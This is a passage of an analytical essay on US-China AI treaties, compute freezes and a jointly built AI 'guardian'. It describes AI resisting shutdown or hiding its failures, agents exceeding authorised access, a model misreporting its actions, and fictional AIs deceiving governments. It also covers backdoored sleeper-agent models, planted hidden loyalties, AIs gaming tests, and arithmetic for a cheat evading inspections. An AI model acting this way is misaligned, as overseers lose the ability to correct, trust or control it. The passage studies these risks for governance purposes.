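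Chan, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allowed. Both spoke before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump announced joint guardrails the day after he met Xi, which shows that positions can change within weeks, though so far only the rhetoric has changed.

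### What might speed agreement

A crisis could help governments agree in time. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in about ten days, and it took effect in October. The three countries had already held five years of unsuccessful talks, and they left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. AI diplomats have less earlier work to build on. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019, according to Tsinghua's CISS, and have published reports on terminology, which may spare official negotiators some arguments over definitions.

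Governments can also develop ways to check compliance before they agree on what to check. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to prepare, which is most of the time left before Kokotajlo's median date. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends starting research early, because it can lower the costs and security worries that make governments reluctant to sign. Earlier experience saved time with New START, which took only 21 months from first talks to entry into force, partly because American and Russian inspectors had spent years learning to do inspections under its predecessor, START I.

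Kokotajlo suggests that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues this would also slow China, since much Chinese progress builds on American work. The United States, as the leader, would go first and bear the risk, as Gromyko wanted in 1946. Kokotajlo also thinks hundreds of officials should stay in constant contact, as American and Soviet staff did during the Second World War, when the two countries planned campaigns together while spying on each other.

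An interim freeze would ease the time pressure more than any change in diplomatic method. In late 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests while they negotiated. The pause had no treaty or inspectors behind it, yet it lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing. A pause in AI training of that length would be long enough to complete a treaty on the ABM Treaty's schedule. But each government would have to trust that the other had really stopped, and a secret training run is much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

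## Holding everyone back while a joint guardian is built

If the main powers agreed on a mandate, they would first have to freeze dangerous AI projects, then check that the freeze holds, build the guardian together, and finally hand enforcement over to it. Until the handover, people would have to find and stop dangerous projects themselves, for at least the 21 months that the conversion takes in the first example.

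### The freeze

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen draft articles, with a commentary, on what a freeze would involve. The group, which includes Barnett, works on MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Under their proposal, governments and inspectors, rather than an AI guardian, would enforce a halt until alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and experts broadly agreed on how to make superintelligence safe.

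A joint guardian would probably violate the agreement, which defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A machine able to overrule every government might well fit that definition. The United States and China would have to amend the text before they could start building the guardian.

The draft measures a training run in FLOP, the arithmetic operations that chips perform. These are its limits:

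| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model from before the treaty | Forbidden |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is a third of the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because methods improve, so a model trained with that much compute will be more capable by the time a treaty takes effect. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The limit for retraining older models is lower because 50 to 100 of them had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments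 cannot stop people from running them, but they can prevent large-scale retraining.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, would have to be kept at a site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Each government would have 120 days to find the clusters above this limit on its territory, move them to declared sites and register them, and would then update the register every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips but would need approval to move them. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors.

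A limit on training would not be enough, because researchers could keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations. The draft therefore bans research into better general training methods, better AI chips, and ways to train a large model on scattered machines. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To enforce the ban, officials would interview AI researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. People who reported violations could get asylum for themselves and their families.

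A government that suspected another of cheating would complain to it directly. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was poor, inspectors could demand entry to a site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. Penalties would start with closer monitoring and sanctions, and could escalate to sabotage or military action against AI hardware. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters first.

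The council in charge would begin with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to each surprise inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting each country run its own intelligence effort and act on what it finds. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a variant in which a council of 15 members can order an inspection by majority vote. No government could then veto an inspection of its own territory, but the two countries whose consent matters most would have less reason to sign.

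### Checking that it holds

Large data centres are easy to find because of their size and the power they use. Scher and colleagues think countries could hardly hide a site with 100,000 H100s, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

Inspectors then have to know what the chips are doing. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario with technical appendices, points out that this is simplest to check if every AI chip is switched off. That would also shut down every useful AI service, so the draft lets people go on running permitted models. Inspectors could measure power use, repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match, or connect the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster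 connections than running a finished model, so slow cables would prevent training but still let people use permitted models.

Tamper-resistant devices built into the chips could eventually do much of this remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good ones would take two to five years to develop, longer than the 21-month conversion. A guardian project that started soon would therefore have to rely on people on site.

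In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable of doing much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors under the draft could concentrate on training. That assumption is now out of date, because a year later AI was already doing part of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic. A freeze that began in 2027 would also have to stop people from using finished models for forbidden research. Scher and colleagues warn that checks on this use would be more invasive, and might become impossible if models improve enough.

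### How long a cheat would need

Breakout time is the time a party that quits or cheats on an agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at half its top speed in a common low-precision format, which gives about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. A run of *F* FLOP on *N* chips therefore takes

*F* / (*N* × 8.6 × 10¹⁹) days.

Sixteen chips need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

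Suppose a government has hidden 10,000 H100s in ten sites of 1,000 each. The chips would cost a little over 300 million dollars at 2025 prices. If linking the sites doesn't slow the computation, the government passes the forbidden threshold in 28 hours, long before anyone has to answer a complaint.

However, passing the threshold does not give it an AGI. Nobody knows how much training compute an AGI needs, but if it needs 10²⁷ FLOP with the methods available on the first day of the freeze, the hidden chips would take 3.2 years to train one. If algorithms improve, a run that starts later would take less time. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year, while MIRI's more recent median estimate was sixteenfold.

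| Run starts | No improvement | Threefold a year | Sixteenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first day | 3.2 years | 3.2 years | 3.2 years |
| After one year | 3.2 years | 13 months | 10 weeks |
| After two years | 3.2 years | 4 months | 5 days |
| After three years | 3.2 years | 6 weeks | 7 hours |

A patient cheat would wait for better algorithms before starting the run. If algorithms improve by a factor of *a* each year and the run starts after *y* years, it ends after *y* + 3.2/*aʸ* years. This total is smallest when *aʸ* = 3.2 ln *a*. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the cheat should start after 14 months and would finish after 25. If they improve sixteenfold, the cheat should start after nine months and would finish after 14.

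The joint guardian takes 21 months, so it arrives four months before the cheat's AGI at the slower rate of improvement and seven months after it at the faster rate. Finding half of the hidden chips would delay the cheat by ln 2 / ln *a* years, which is nearly eight months at the slower rate and three at the faster one. For the guardian to arrive first at the faster rate, inspectors would have to find more than four fifths of the chips. In this example, limiting research matters at least as much as finding hidden chips.

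The research ban is meant to slow that improvement, and the cheat might also lose months to failed experiments. But the cheat could start with a stolen or downloaded model and skip most of the training. Ten thousand H100s would take less than three hours to exceed the draft's limit for retraining old models.

A country could move faster still by defying the agreement openly. If it expelled the inspectors and seized a million H100s in its own registered data centres, it could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 12 days. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan may leave breakout time too short. If governments destroyed existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the use of safe AI. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips because they are optimistic that good monitoring and determined enforcement would be enough.

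### The dilemma of the strong freeze

A freeze strong enough to protect the guardian's builders would already do most of the guardian's job, because its inspectors would have to find and stop AGI projects all over the world and keep up with new methods. Under a weaker freeze, rivals would go on racing in secret and might finish first. Scher and colleagues do not discuss this dilemma, since they propose no guardian. It is inferred by comparing what they ask of inspectors with what a guardian is supposed to do.

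A defender of the guardian can answer that people may be able to keep up a freeze for a few years but not for generations. The table shows how likely a freeze is to survive if its chance of failing is the same every year. The yearly chances are invented.

| Chance of failure each year | Survives 21 months | Survives 10 years | Survives 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 91% | 60% | 21% |
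| 20% | 68% | 11% | 0.1% |

If the freeze has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, the defender is right, because it will probably last long enough to build the guardian but not for a generation. At 1 per cent, people can do the guardian's job themselves for a long time. At 20 per cent, the freeze has about a one in three chance of failing while the guardian is still under construction. So the dilemma doesn't hold in every case, but the guardian is clearly useful only if enforcement is fairly good now and will be poor later. Governments would also find it hard to know how good their enforcement was, because even a freeze with a 20 per cent chance of failing each year gets through its first three years about half the time.

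Past arms control agreements give some reason to expect a freeze to erode. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban a class of nuclear missiles indefinitely. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970 and has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining it, and North Korea left and built its own. That is a respectable record for limiting nuclear weapons, but a freeze on superintelligence might not survive one such failure.

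Better algorithms would also gradually weaken the freeze. If they became three times as efficient each year, then after three years one H100 could do more than 16 could at the start, and 16 is the most a person may own without inspection. Eventually dangerous training could run on ordinary home computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. A research ban would slow this progress, but nobody has kept one in force worldwide for decades.

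These are good reasons to want something more durable than human enforcement, but they do not show that anyone needs a guardian soon. If the freeze is likely to hold for ten years, the guardian's builders can spend most of that time on safety research instead of rushing through a 21-month conversion. A guardian is also not automatically permanent. Someone could capture it, or its goals could drift as the world changed, and people who had stopped inspecting laboratories years earlier might be slow to notice.

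Building the guardian also makes the freeze harder to maintain. The joint project needs hundreds of experts doing research that is a crime for everyone else, and any of them could sell or leak it. A few leaked methods might move a cheat from the threefold column of the table towards the sixteenfold one, and a leaked model would be worse.

Unlike a pure halt, though, the joint project would keep advancing the frontier, which would make it harder for a hidden project to catch up. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that a small secret data centre could not compete with large monitored ones, because AI research depends so heavily on computing power. By the same reasoning, a joint project with most of the world's chips could stay ahead of a secret project and might finish a guardian in time to stop it. Whether this advantage outweighs the leaks depends on the joint project's security, which nobody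 can estimate before the project exists.

### Building it together

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would jointly support it, keep it highly secure, share its benefits and ban all other advanced AI development, while narrow AI could continue. The proposal leaves aside the politics of such a ban and the detailed rules for enforcing it. MAGIC would not be a guardian, because member states rather than an AI would enforce the ban. But a guardian project would need the same monopoly and could use a similar organisation.

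The draft treaty contains rules that would suit such a project, although Scher and colleagues wrote them for much smaller training runs. Before training starts, the developers hand over all their code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and either can demand changes. The developers may use only methods from an agreed list and must supply copies of the unfinished model for testing. Under these rules, neither country could train the guardian in a way the other had refused.

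Control of the site is harder to share, because some country has to host it. That country could send in troops and take both the chips and the most advanced AI in the world, a prize that would not exist under a simple halt. Scher and colleagues mention several ways to make quitting the agreement less attractive. Each side could install switches that permanently disable the other's chips. Chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. Or the partners could put important data centres in third countries, as in Plan A.

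These measures all protect hardware, but a thief who had copied the model could run it on hidden chips elsewhere. The partners might encrypt the model so that nobody could run it without a key from each of them. But then either partner could disable the finished guardian by withholding its key, perhaps when the guardian had found a secret laboratory on that partner's territory. To prevent this, the partners would have to give up their keys at the handover, and then they could no longer stop a guardian that turned out to be faulty.

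### Hidden loyalties

A partner might let the project go ahead and secretly arrange for the guardian to obey only that partner. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how a few executives and security staff could do this inside one company. They would train the AI to be secretly loyal to them and have each generation build the next with the same loyalty, while users saw only an obedient and helpful machine. A leader with formal authority over the AI could do the same by ordering it to, and they think this might not be illegal.

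Experiments with smaller models suggest that such a loyalty could be hard to find. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 doctored documents could plant a trigger in a model, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. That trigger only made the model produce gibberish, and a lasting loyalty is surely harder to plant. But inspectors checking the guardian's training data might have to find a few hundred bad documents among billions.

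If the American or Chinese government plants a hidden loyalty in the joint guardian, its own inspectors will not report it, so detection depends on the other country's team. If each honest team has a 70 per cent chance of finding the loyalty, that team will miss it 30 per cent of the time. Adding an independent team from a third country would reduce this to 9 per cent, provided that the teams used different methods and neither government had bribed the third team.

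In *AI 2027* the best protection is an AI that reasons in plain English, which its overseers can read. The company that builds it also lets every member of its oversight committee see the others' conversations with the AI, so that nobody can plot with it in private. A guardian project could adopt both measures. But the readable model in the story is less capable than the one it replaces, and the company later moves to a more advanced design whose reasoning people can no longer read. The partners in a joint project would feel the same pressure to give up readability if they feared that a cheat was catching up.

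### Handing over enforcement

Scher and colleagues don't plan to hand control to an AI, but the way they divide the work suggests a cautious sequence for doing so. The guardian could start by reading chip registers, power records and inspection reports and advising human inspectors where to look. If its advice were useful for long enough, the partners could let it order inspections itself. They would give it the power to disable equipment last, because a mistake in using that power could start a war.

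During the early stages, inspectors could test the guardian by staging violations. They might set up 100 small undeclared clusters in the United States and 100 in China without telling the guardian where they were. If it found 95 in one country and only 70 in the other, the partners would have evidence of bias before they gave it any power. Passing the test would be weaker evidence that it was impartial, since a guardian with a hidden loyalty might recognise the test and behave well until a real case came up. The partners would also need to keep the human inspectors employed after the handover. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the guardian was still doing its job, or take over if it failed.

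### Consensus-1

*AI 2027* includes a fictional guardian of this kind, an AI called Consensus-1 that American and Chinese superintelligences design together to enforce a peace treaty. It appears in both of the scenario's endings and goes wrong in a different way in each.

In the "race" ending, the joint guardian arrives in the chapter "2029: The Deal". The American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese counterpart propose to end an arms race by replacing themselves with a successor, Consensus-1, that would want both countries to flourish. International monitors watch the Americans replace their old AI, and the Chinese do the same. But neither of the old AIs had the goals that its makers intended, and Consensus-1 is really a compromise between those unintended goals. It has no rival left to stop it, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its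 factories.

In the "slowdown" ending, Consensus-1 appears in the section "July 2028: The Deal". The American AI, Safer-4, is loyal to its owners, while China's DeepCent-2 secretly cares nothing for China. The two AIs privately agree to divide the resources of space and write a decoy treaty for the public. Consensus-1 enforces the private agreement regardless of any later orders or retraining. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but DeepCent-2 deceives Beijing, and in 2030 the AIs help to overthrow the Chinese government. Consensus-1 works as its designers intended in this ending, but it fails as a joint guardian because the Chinese government never agreed to the real terms.

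Both countries install the guardian by replacing their chips, at the same pace, with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. Once a country has replaced 30 per cent of its chips, a government that broke the treaty would have to fight that part of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. The partners would not need to find every hidden data centre first, since the new AIs would track down the rest.

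These precautions do not help, because in both endings people let the old AIs design the new one. In the slowdown ending, the Americans suspect DeepCent-2 and offer the Chinese a series of tests. DeepCent-2 passes, but the Chinese run the tests in data centres where it may already control security. By then no human can check the AIs' work directly.

The story also leaves out the freeze. In the slowdown ending, diplomats meeting in December 2027 consider halting AI development, merging their research into one project or setting up an inspection agency, but their governments do none of these. By the time they make a deal, both sides have AIs much smarter than the people negotiating. On the treaty route the freeze comes first, so the inspectors would at least start with machines they had some chance of understanding.

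Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend neither ending. A story cannot show how likely such a failure is. They say that people who can make a superintelligence follow a written specification can also make it follow a treaty, so Consensus-1 becomes possible only once someone has solved the alignment problem. Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection to the Nanny therefore applies to a joint guardian too.

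## Deciding whether to switch the guardian on

A builder with a finished guardian can keep testing it, or run it before a rival runs something worse. Tan points out that in ordinary product development, safety testing at worst loses a developer some time, money and reputation. With AGI, testing also affects whether the launch ends in success or ruin, and delay is dangerous because rivals are still working. A builder willing to quantify the dangers of launching too early and of waiting too long can compare them.

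### The switch-on calculation

Suppose the guardian has a 30 per cent chance of failing catastrophically if the builder launches it today. Each month of testing and repair cuts that chance by a tenth, and in each month before launch rivals have a 2.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A guardian that works ends the danger for good. If the builder launches after *t* months, the chance of a good outcome is

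0.975ᵗ × (1 − 0.3 × 0.9ᵗ)

The first factor is the chance that no rival has caused a catastrophe by then, and the second is the chance that the guardian works. The last column of the table shows what happens if a treaty cuts the rivals' risk to 0.5 per cent a month, which changes 0.975 to 0.995.

| Months of testing | Chance the guardian fails | Good outcome, rivals at 2.5% a month | Good outcome, rivals at 0.5% a month |
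|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 4 | 19.7% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| 8 | 12.9% | 71.1% | 83.7% |
| 12 | 8.5% | 67.5% | 86.2% |
| 18 | 4.5% | 60.5% | 87.3% |
| 24 | 2.4% | 53.2% | 86.5% |

Without the treaty, the best time to switch the guardian on is after about four months, when it still has nearly a 20 per cent chance of failing. With the treaty, the best time is after about 18 months, when that chance is near 4.5 per cent.

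The builder can find these dates by asking each month whether one more month is worth it. Let *r* be the current chance of failure and *h* the rivals' monthly risk. Launching now succeeds with probability 1 − *r*, and launching in a month succeeds with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − 0.9*r*). Waiting is better as long as

*r* > *h* / (0.1 + 0.9*h*)

For *h* = 2.5 per cent, the threshold is 20.4 per cent. The guardian's chance of failure is 21.9 per cent after three months and 19.7 per cent after four, so the builder launches after four months. For *h* = 0.5 per cent, the threshold is 4.8 per cent, and the guardian's chance of failure falls below it in month 18.

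The treaty raises the best achievable chance from about 73 to 87 per cent. If the builder still launched after four months, the lower risk of a rival catastrophe would raise the chance to 79 per cent. The rest of the gain comes from 14 more months of testing.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* derives the same kind of rule for humanity. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional gain in the chance of success equals the yearly background risk of extinction. If safety work cuts the launch risk by 10 per cent a year and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity should launch once the launch risk is down to about 1 per cent. But an actor that cares mainly about its own survival faces more dangers than humanity does, and so accepts a riskier launch. A government that put the danger to itself at 1 per cent a year would launch once the launch risk was down to about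 9 per cent. A safety advance can therefore backfire in another way. If it cut the launch risk from 12 per cent to 6, that government would launch even though everyone else would be better off waiting.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the people who would die of ordinary causes during a delay, rather than the risk that a rival finishes first. He counts only people alive now, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if they survive it. On those figures, launching at once is better for them than never launching unless the chance of killing everyone is above 97 per cent. When he adds the assumption that safety work lowers this risk over time, the best course in many of his examples is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years, because researchers learn fastest once they have the real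 system to study.

That last point is useful to a guardian builder, whose first months of testing may be more valuable than later ones. Bostrom's tolerance for risk is harder to apply to a guardian, because most of the benefit he counts comes from medicine, and a guardian that only closes AGI projects would not cure anyone. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

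### What the calculation leaves out

In the table, a failed guardian and a rival's catastrophe are equally bad. A failed guardian could be worse, since it would already have worldwide surveillance and the power to stop anyone who tried to correct it. If the builder counts that failure as twice as bad, the threshold halves to 10.2 per cent and the best launch date moves from month 4 to month 11. If the builder counts it as half as bad, perhaps because it expects a rival's AI to kill everyone and a failed guardian only to govern badly, the threshold rises above 30 per cent and the best time to launch is immediately.

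The estimates could easily be wrong. If the guardian's chance of failing is really 60 per cent at the start, a builder that launches after four months runs a 39 per cent risk while believing the risk is half that. A builder that puts its rivals' monthly risk at 5 per cent, when it is really 2.5 per cent, would launch without any testing. A company or government that regards any success by a competitor as a catastrophe is likely to overestimate the risk in this way.

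The risk from rivals is also unlikely to be constant. It should be low while the builder's lead lasts and then jump. If the risk were zero for four months and 5 per cent a month afterwards, the builder should spend all four months testing and launch on the day its lead ran out.

Test errors may be correlated, so that every test misses the same fault. Suppose 10 of the original 30 percentage points of risk come from a fault that no available test can find. The builder should then launch after one month, with a 28 per cent chance of failure. If testing can find every fault but cuts the risk by only 5 per cent a month, the builder should launch immediately. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his own model, where both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch.

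The arithmetic implies, oddly, that a builder unable to test its guardian properly should launch it sooner. It is correct, but includes only two choices, testing or launching. A real builder could also try to reduce the danger from rivals, start again with a design that is easier to test, or abandon the guardian.

The formula assumes that rivals will stay equally dangerous forever. Any constant monthly risk eventually adds up to near certainty, so under this assumption launching at some point always beats never launching, however dangerous the guardian is. But governments might introduce lasting controls, or somebody might find a reliable way to make AGI safe. At a risk of 2.5 per cent a month, never launching is better if the danger will end within about a year. Under the treaty, that period rises to about 27 months. The treaty that gives the builder time to test the guardian could therefore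 also make it unnecessary, and people who have spent years building it may be slow to recognise this.

### When the most optimistic project decides

Even if every project does this calculation honestly, one could still launch too early. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies cases where any one of several actors can take a step that affects everybody. Since one actor is enough, the most optimistic one determines whether the step is taken. If five projects each have a guardian that is not ready, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging this and launching, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

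Nobody in this example has to be selfish or reckless. In the general model, each actor wants to take the step only if it would do good, but estimates its value with a random error that is as likely to be too low as too high. If the step is harmful by one standard deviation of that error, a single actor takes it 16 per cent of the time, while at least one member of a group of four takes it about half the time. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is usually the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

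One of the paper's historical cases closely resembles a guardian builder's dilemma. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and started the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

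Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. One is for the actors to share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. But guardian projects that do this show competitors how close they are to finishing, which can make a race more dangerous. The actors may also still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

If the projects cannot talk to each other, each can correct its own judgement by estimating what the step is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and declined. When the true value and the errors in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1, an actor that knows of one other should act only if its initial estimate is above 0.54. With three others, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes the related point that the curse is not a flaw in collective action that afflicts all agents, however rational. This correction is hard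 to apply in a race, because a rival's inaction may mean only that its guardian is unfinished.

The remaining remedy is to act as the group decides while keeping one's own opinion, or, in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought". The actors might follow an existing law or hold a majority vote. With five independent projects, a majority would approve an unready guardian only if at least three were wrong, and the chance of that is under 1 per cent. National law helps less, because it binds only one country's laboratories and leaves the most optimistic country to decide for the rest. A vote among the projects also excludes everyone else who would live under the guardian, including those who never built one because they thought it too dangerous.

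Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem. If five governments must all consent, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one blocks a ready guardian is again 41 per cent. Majority voting makes both errors unlikely but, as with the five officials, only if the voters judge independently. If all five rely on the same flawed test, the chance of a mistake is 10 per cent under any voting rule.

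Bostrom and colleagues admit that a rule against acting alone might have done harm in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this as the main lesson of the historical record. Even if that is right, other people could answer and correct most of history's dissidents. They might not be able to correct a guardian that resists interference, and even that paper says the curse is worse when a step is irreversible.

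A guardian's value depends heavily on its builder, but the model assumes that the step is worth the same whoever takes it. As in Tan's model, each project may think its own guardian the safest, and it will then count the other four projects as part of the risk from rivals. By the example's figures, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one of those four misjudges its guardian. A project that fears this has a reason to launch sooner, so awareness of the curse can make the curse worse unless the projects agree on a remedy.

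### Evidence that the guardian is ready

Testing can improve a guardian, or it can tell the builder how safe the guardian already is. The switch-on calculation merges the two. To separate them, suppose the builder repairs nothing and only learns from tests. A sound guardian always passes, and an unsound one passes with probability *q*. Starting from a 30 per cent chance that the guardian is unsound, a pass leaves the builder with a chance of

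0.3*q* / (0.3*q* + 0.7)

*q* is the chance that an unsound guardian passes the tests. If *q* is one half, a pass lowers the chance that the guardian is unsound to 18 per cent. The treaty builder launches at 4.5 per cent, which requires a *q* of about 11 per cent, so the tests must catch almost nine in ten unsound guardians. If an unsound guardian recognises a test and behaves well until it is over, *q* is close to 1 and a pass barely lowers the chance that the guardian is unsound.

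One version of Bostrom's model includes imperfect tests, each of which the system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk at the time. Very dangerous systems tend to fail repeatedly, but the tests usually cannot distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. If the risk stays constant, a system passes five tests in a row 59 per cent of the time at a 10 per cent risk, 33 per cent of the time at a 20 per cent risk, and about 0.03 per cent of the time at an 80 per cent risk. Such tests can therefore rule out a terrible guardian but cannot confirm that a guardian's risk is as low as 4.5 per cent.

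He concludes that a builder should choose a policy instead of a launch date, launching early if the tests go well and continuing to work if they do not. This helps only if the people in charge hold off launching after a bad result. A builder that repeats a failed test until the guardian passes, without fixing anything, raises a *q* of 50 per cent to 88 per cent within three attempts.

Tests of advanced systems can find agents going beyond what their developers authorised, as agents did in the 2026 break-ins that led OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* lists two OpenAI cases: a breach of the developer platform Hugging Face and another model's access to an Australian health database. A guardian would be far more capable than these agents and would have legitimate access to many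 more systems.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

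This shows that internal tests can find a serious fault and that a company will sometimes act on the result. But the testers could see the faults, so the case is not evidence about faults that a model successfully hides. The company also gave up fairly little by stopping. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a report that OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it in later versions. A guardian builder that expected to lose the race by stopping would be under much greater pressure to explain away a bad result.

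The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases, but OpenAI called full ones an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

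*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's Chinese account of the guidelines, describes how the review would work. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security hole, the company must be ready to pause every affected run at once.

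A guardian project could use the same procedure, with dissenters from rival countries. Individual vetoes will stop some sound runs. If three reviewers each independently refuse a sound run one time in ten, they would stop 27 per cent of them. During training this only causes delay, though a builder in a race has less time to spare. It is harder to make a safety case that covers all the conditions the guardian would face. Unlike an aircraft, which flies within known limits, a guardian would act on the whole world, against people trying to deceive it, and would change the conditions in which it works.

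According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models without live internet access, isolates them in sandboxes and monitors what they do. A model needs a further safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before the public can. As access widens, the company relies more on alignment and less on confinement. A guardian needs more access than any product, so its builder would have to rely on alignment even more, though OpenAI considered it the least certain safeguard during training.

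### Trials, off switches and expiry dates

A limited trial could supply evidence that a sandbox cannot. A consenting country might let the guardian monitor its data centres for a few months and disable equipment there, with human inspectors checking each decision. Rivals elsewhere would keep working during the trial, so a month of trial adds as much risk that one of them succeeds first as a month of testing does, and is worthwhile only if it reveals more. Suppose that, after the four months of testing in the first example, a trial would cut the chance of failure by a fifth each month. Three months of trial would then reduce that chance from 19.7 per cent to about 10 and raise the chance of a good outcome from 73 to 75 per cent.

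A trial in one country does not show what the guardian would do once nobody could overrule it. The trial also lets rivals study how the guardian searches and what it overlooks.

The builder could take more risk if a failed launch were reversible. With an off switch that works in four failures out of five, a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe becomes 6 per cent. That is below the 20.4 per cent threshold, so the builder could launch without further testing. But the switch has to be that reliable in the most serious failures. A guardian with the wrong goals would have a reason to hide its failure or disable the switch, because it could not pursue those goals once it was off. Even a guardian that wanted only to prevent AGI might resist shutdown, because rivals would resume work without it. Showing that a well-behaved guardian shuts down on command does not rule out such resistance.

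The switch also gives opponents an easier target. They could steal the codes, bribe an official or threaten the government that holds the codes, rather than outwit a superhuman machine. If they have a 1 per cent chance of succeeding each month, they have a 45 per cent chance of switching the guardian off within five years and a 91 per cent chance within 20 years.

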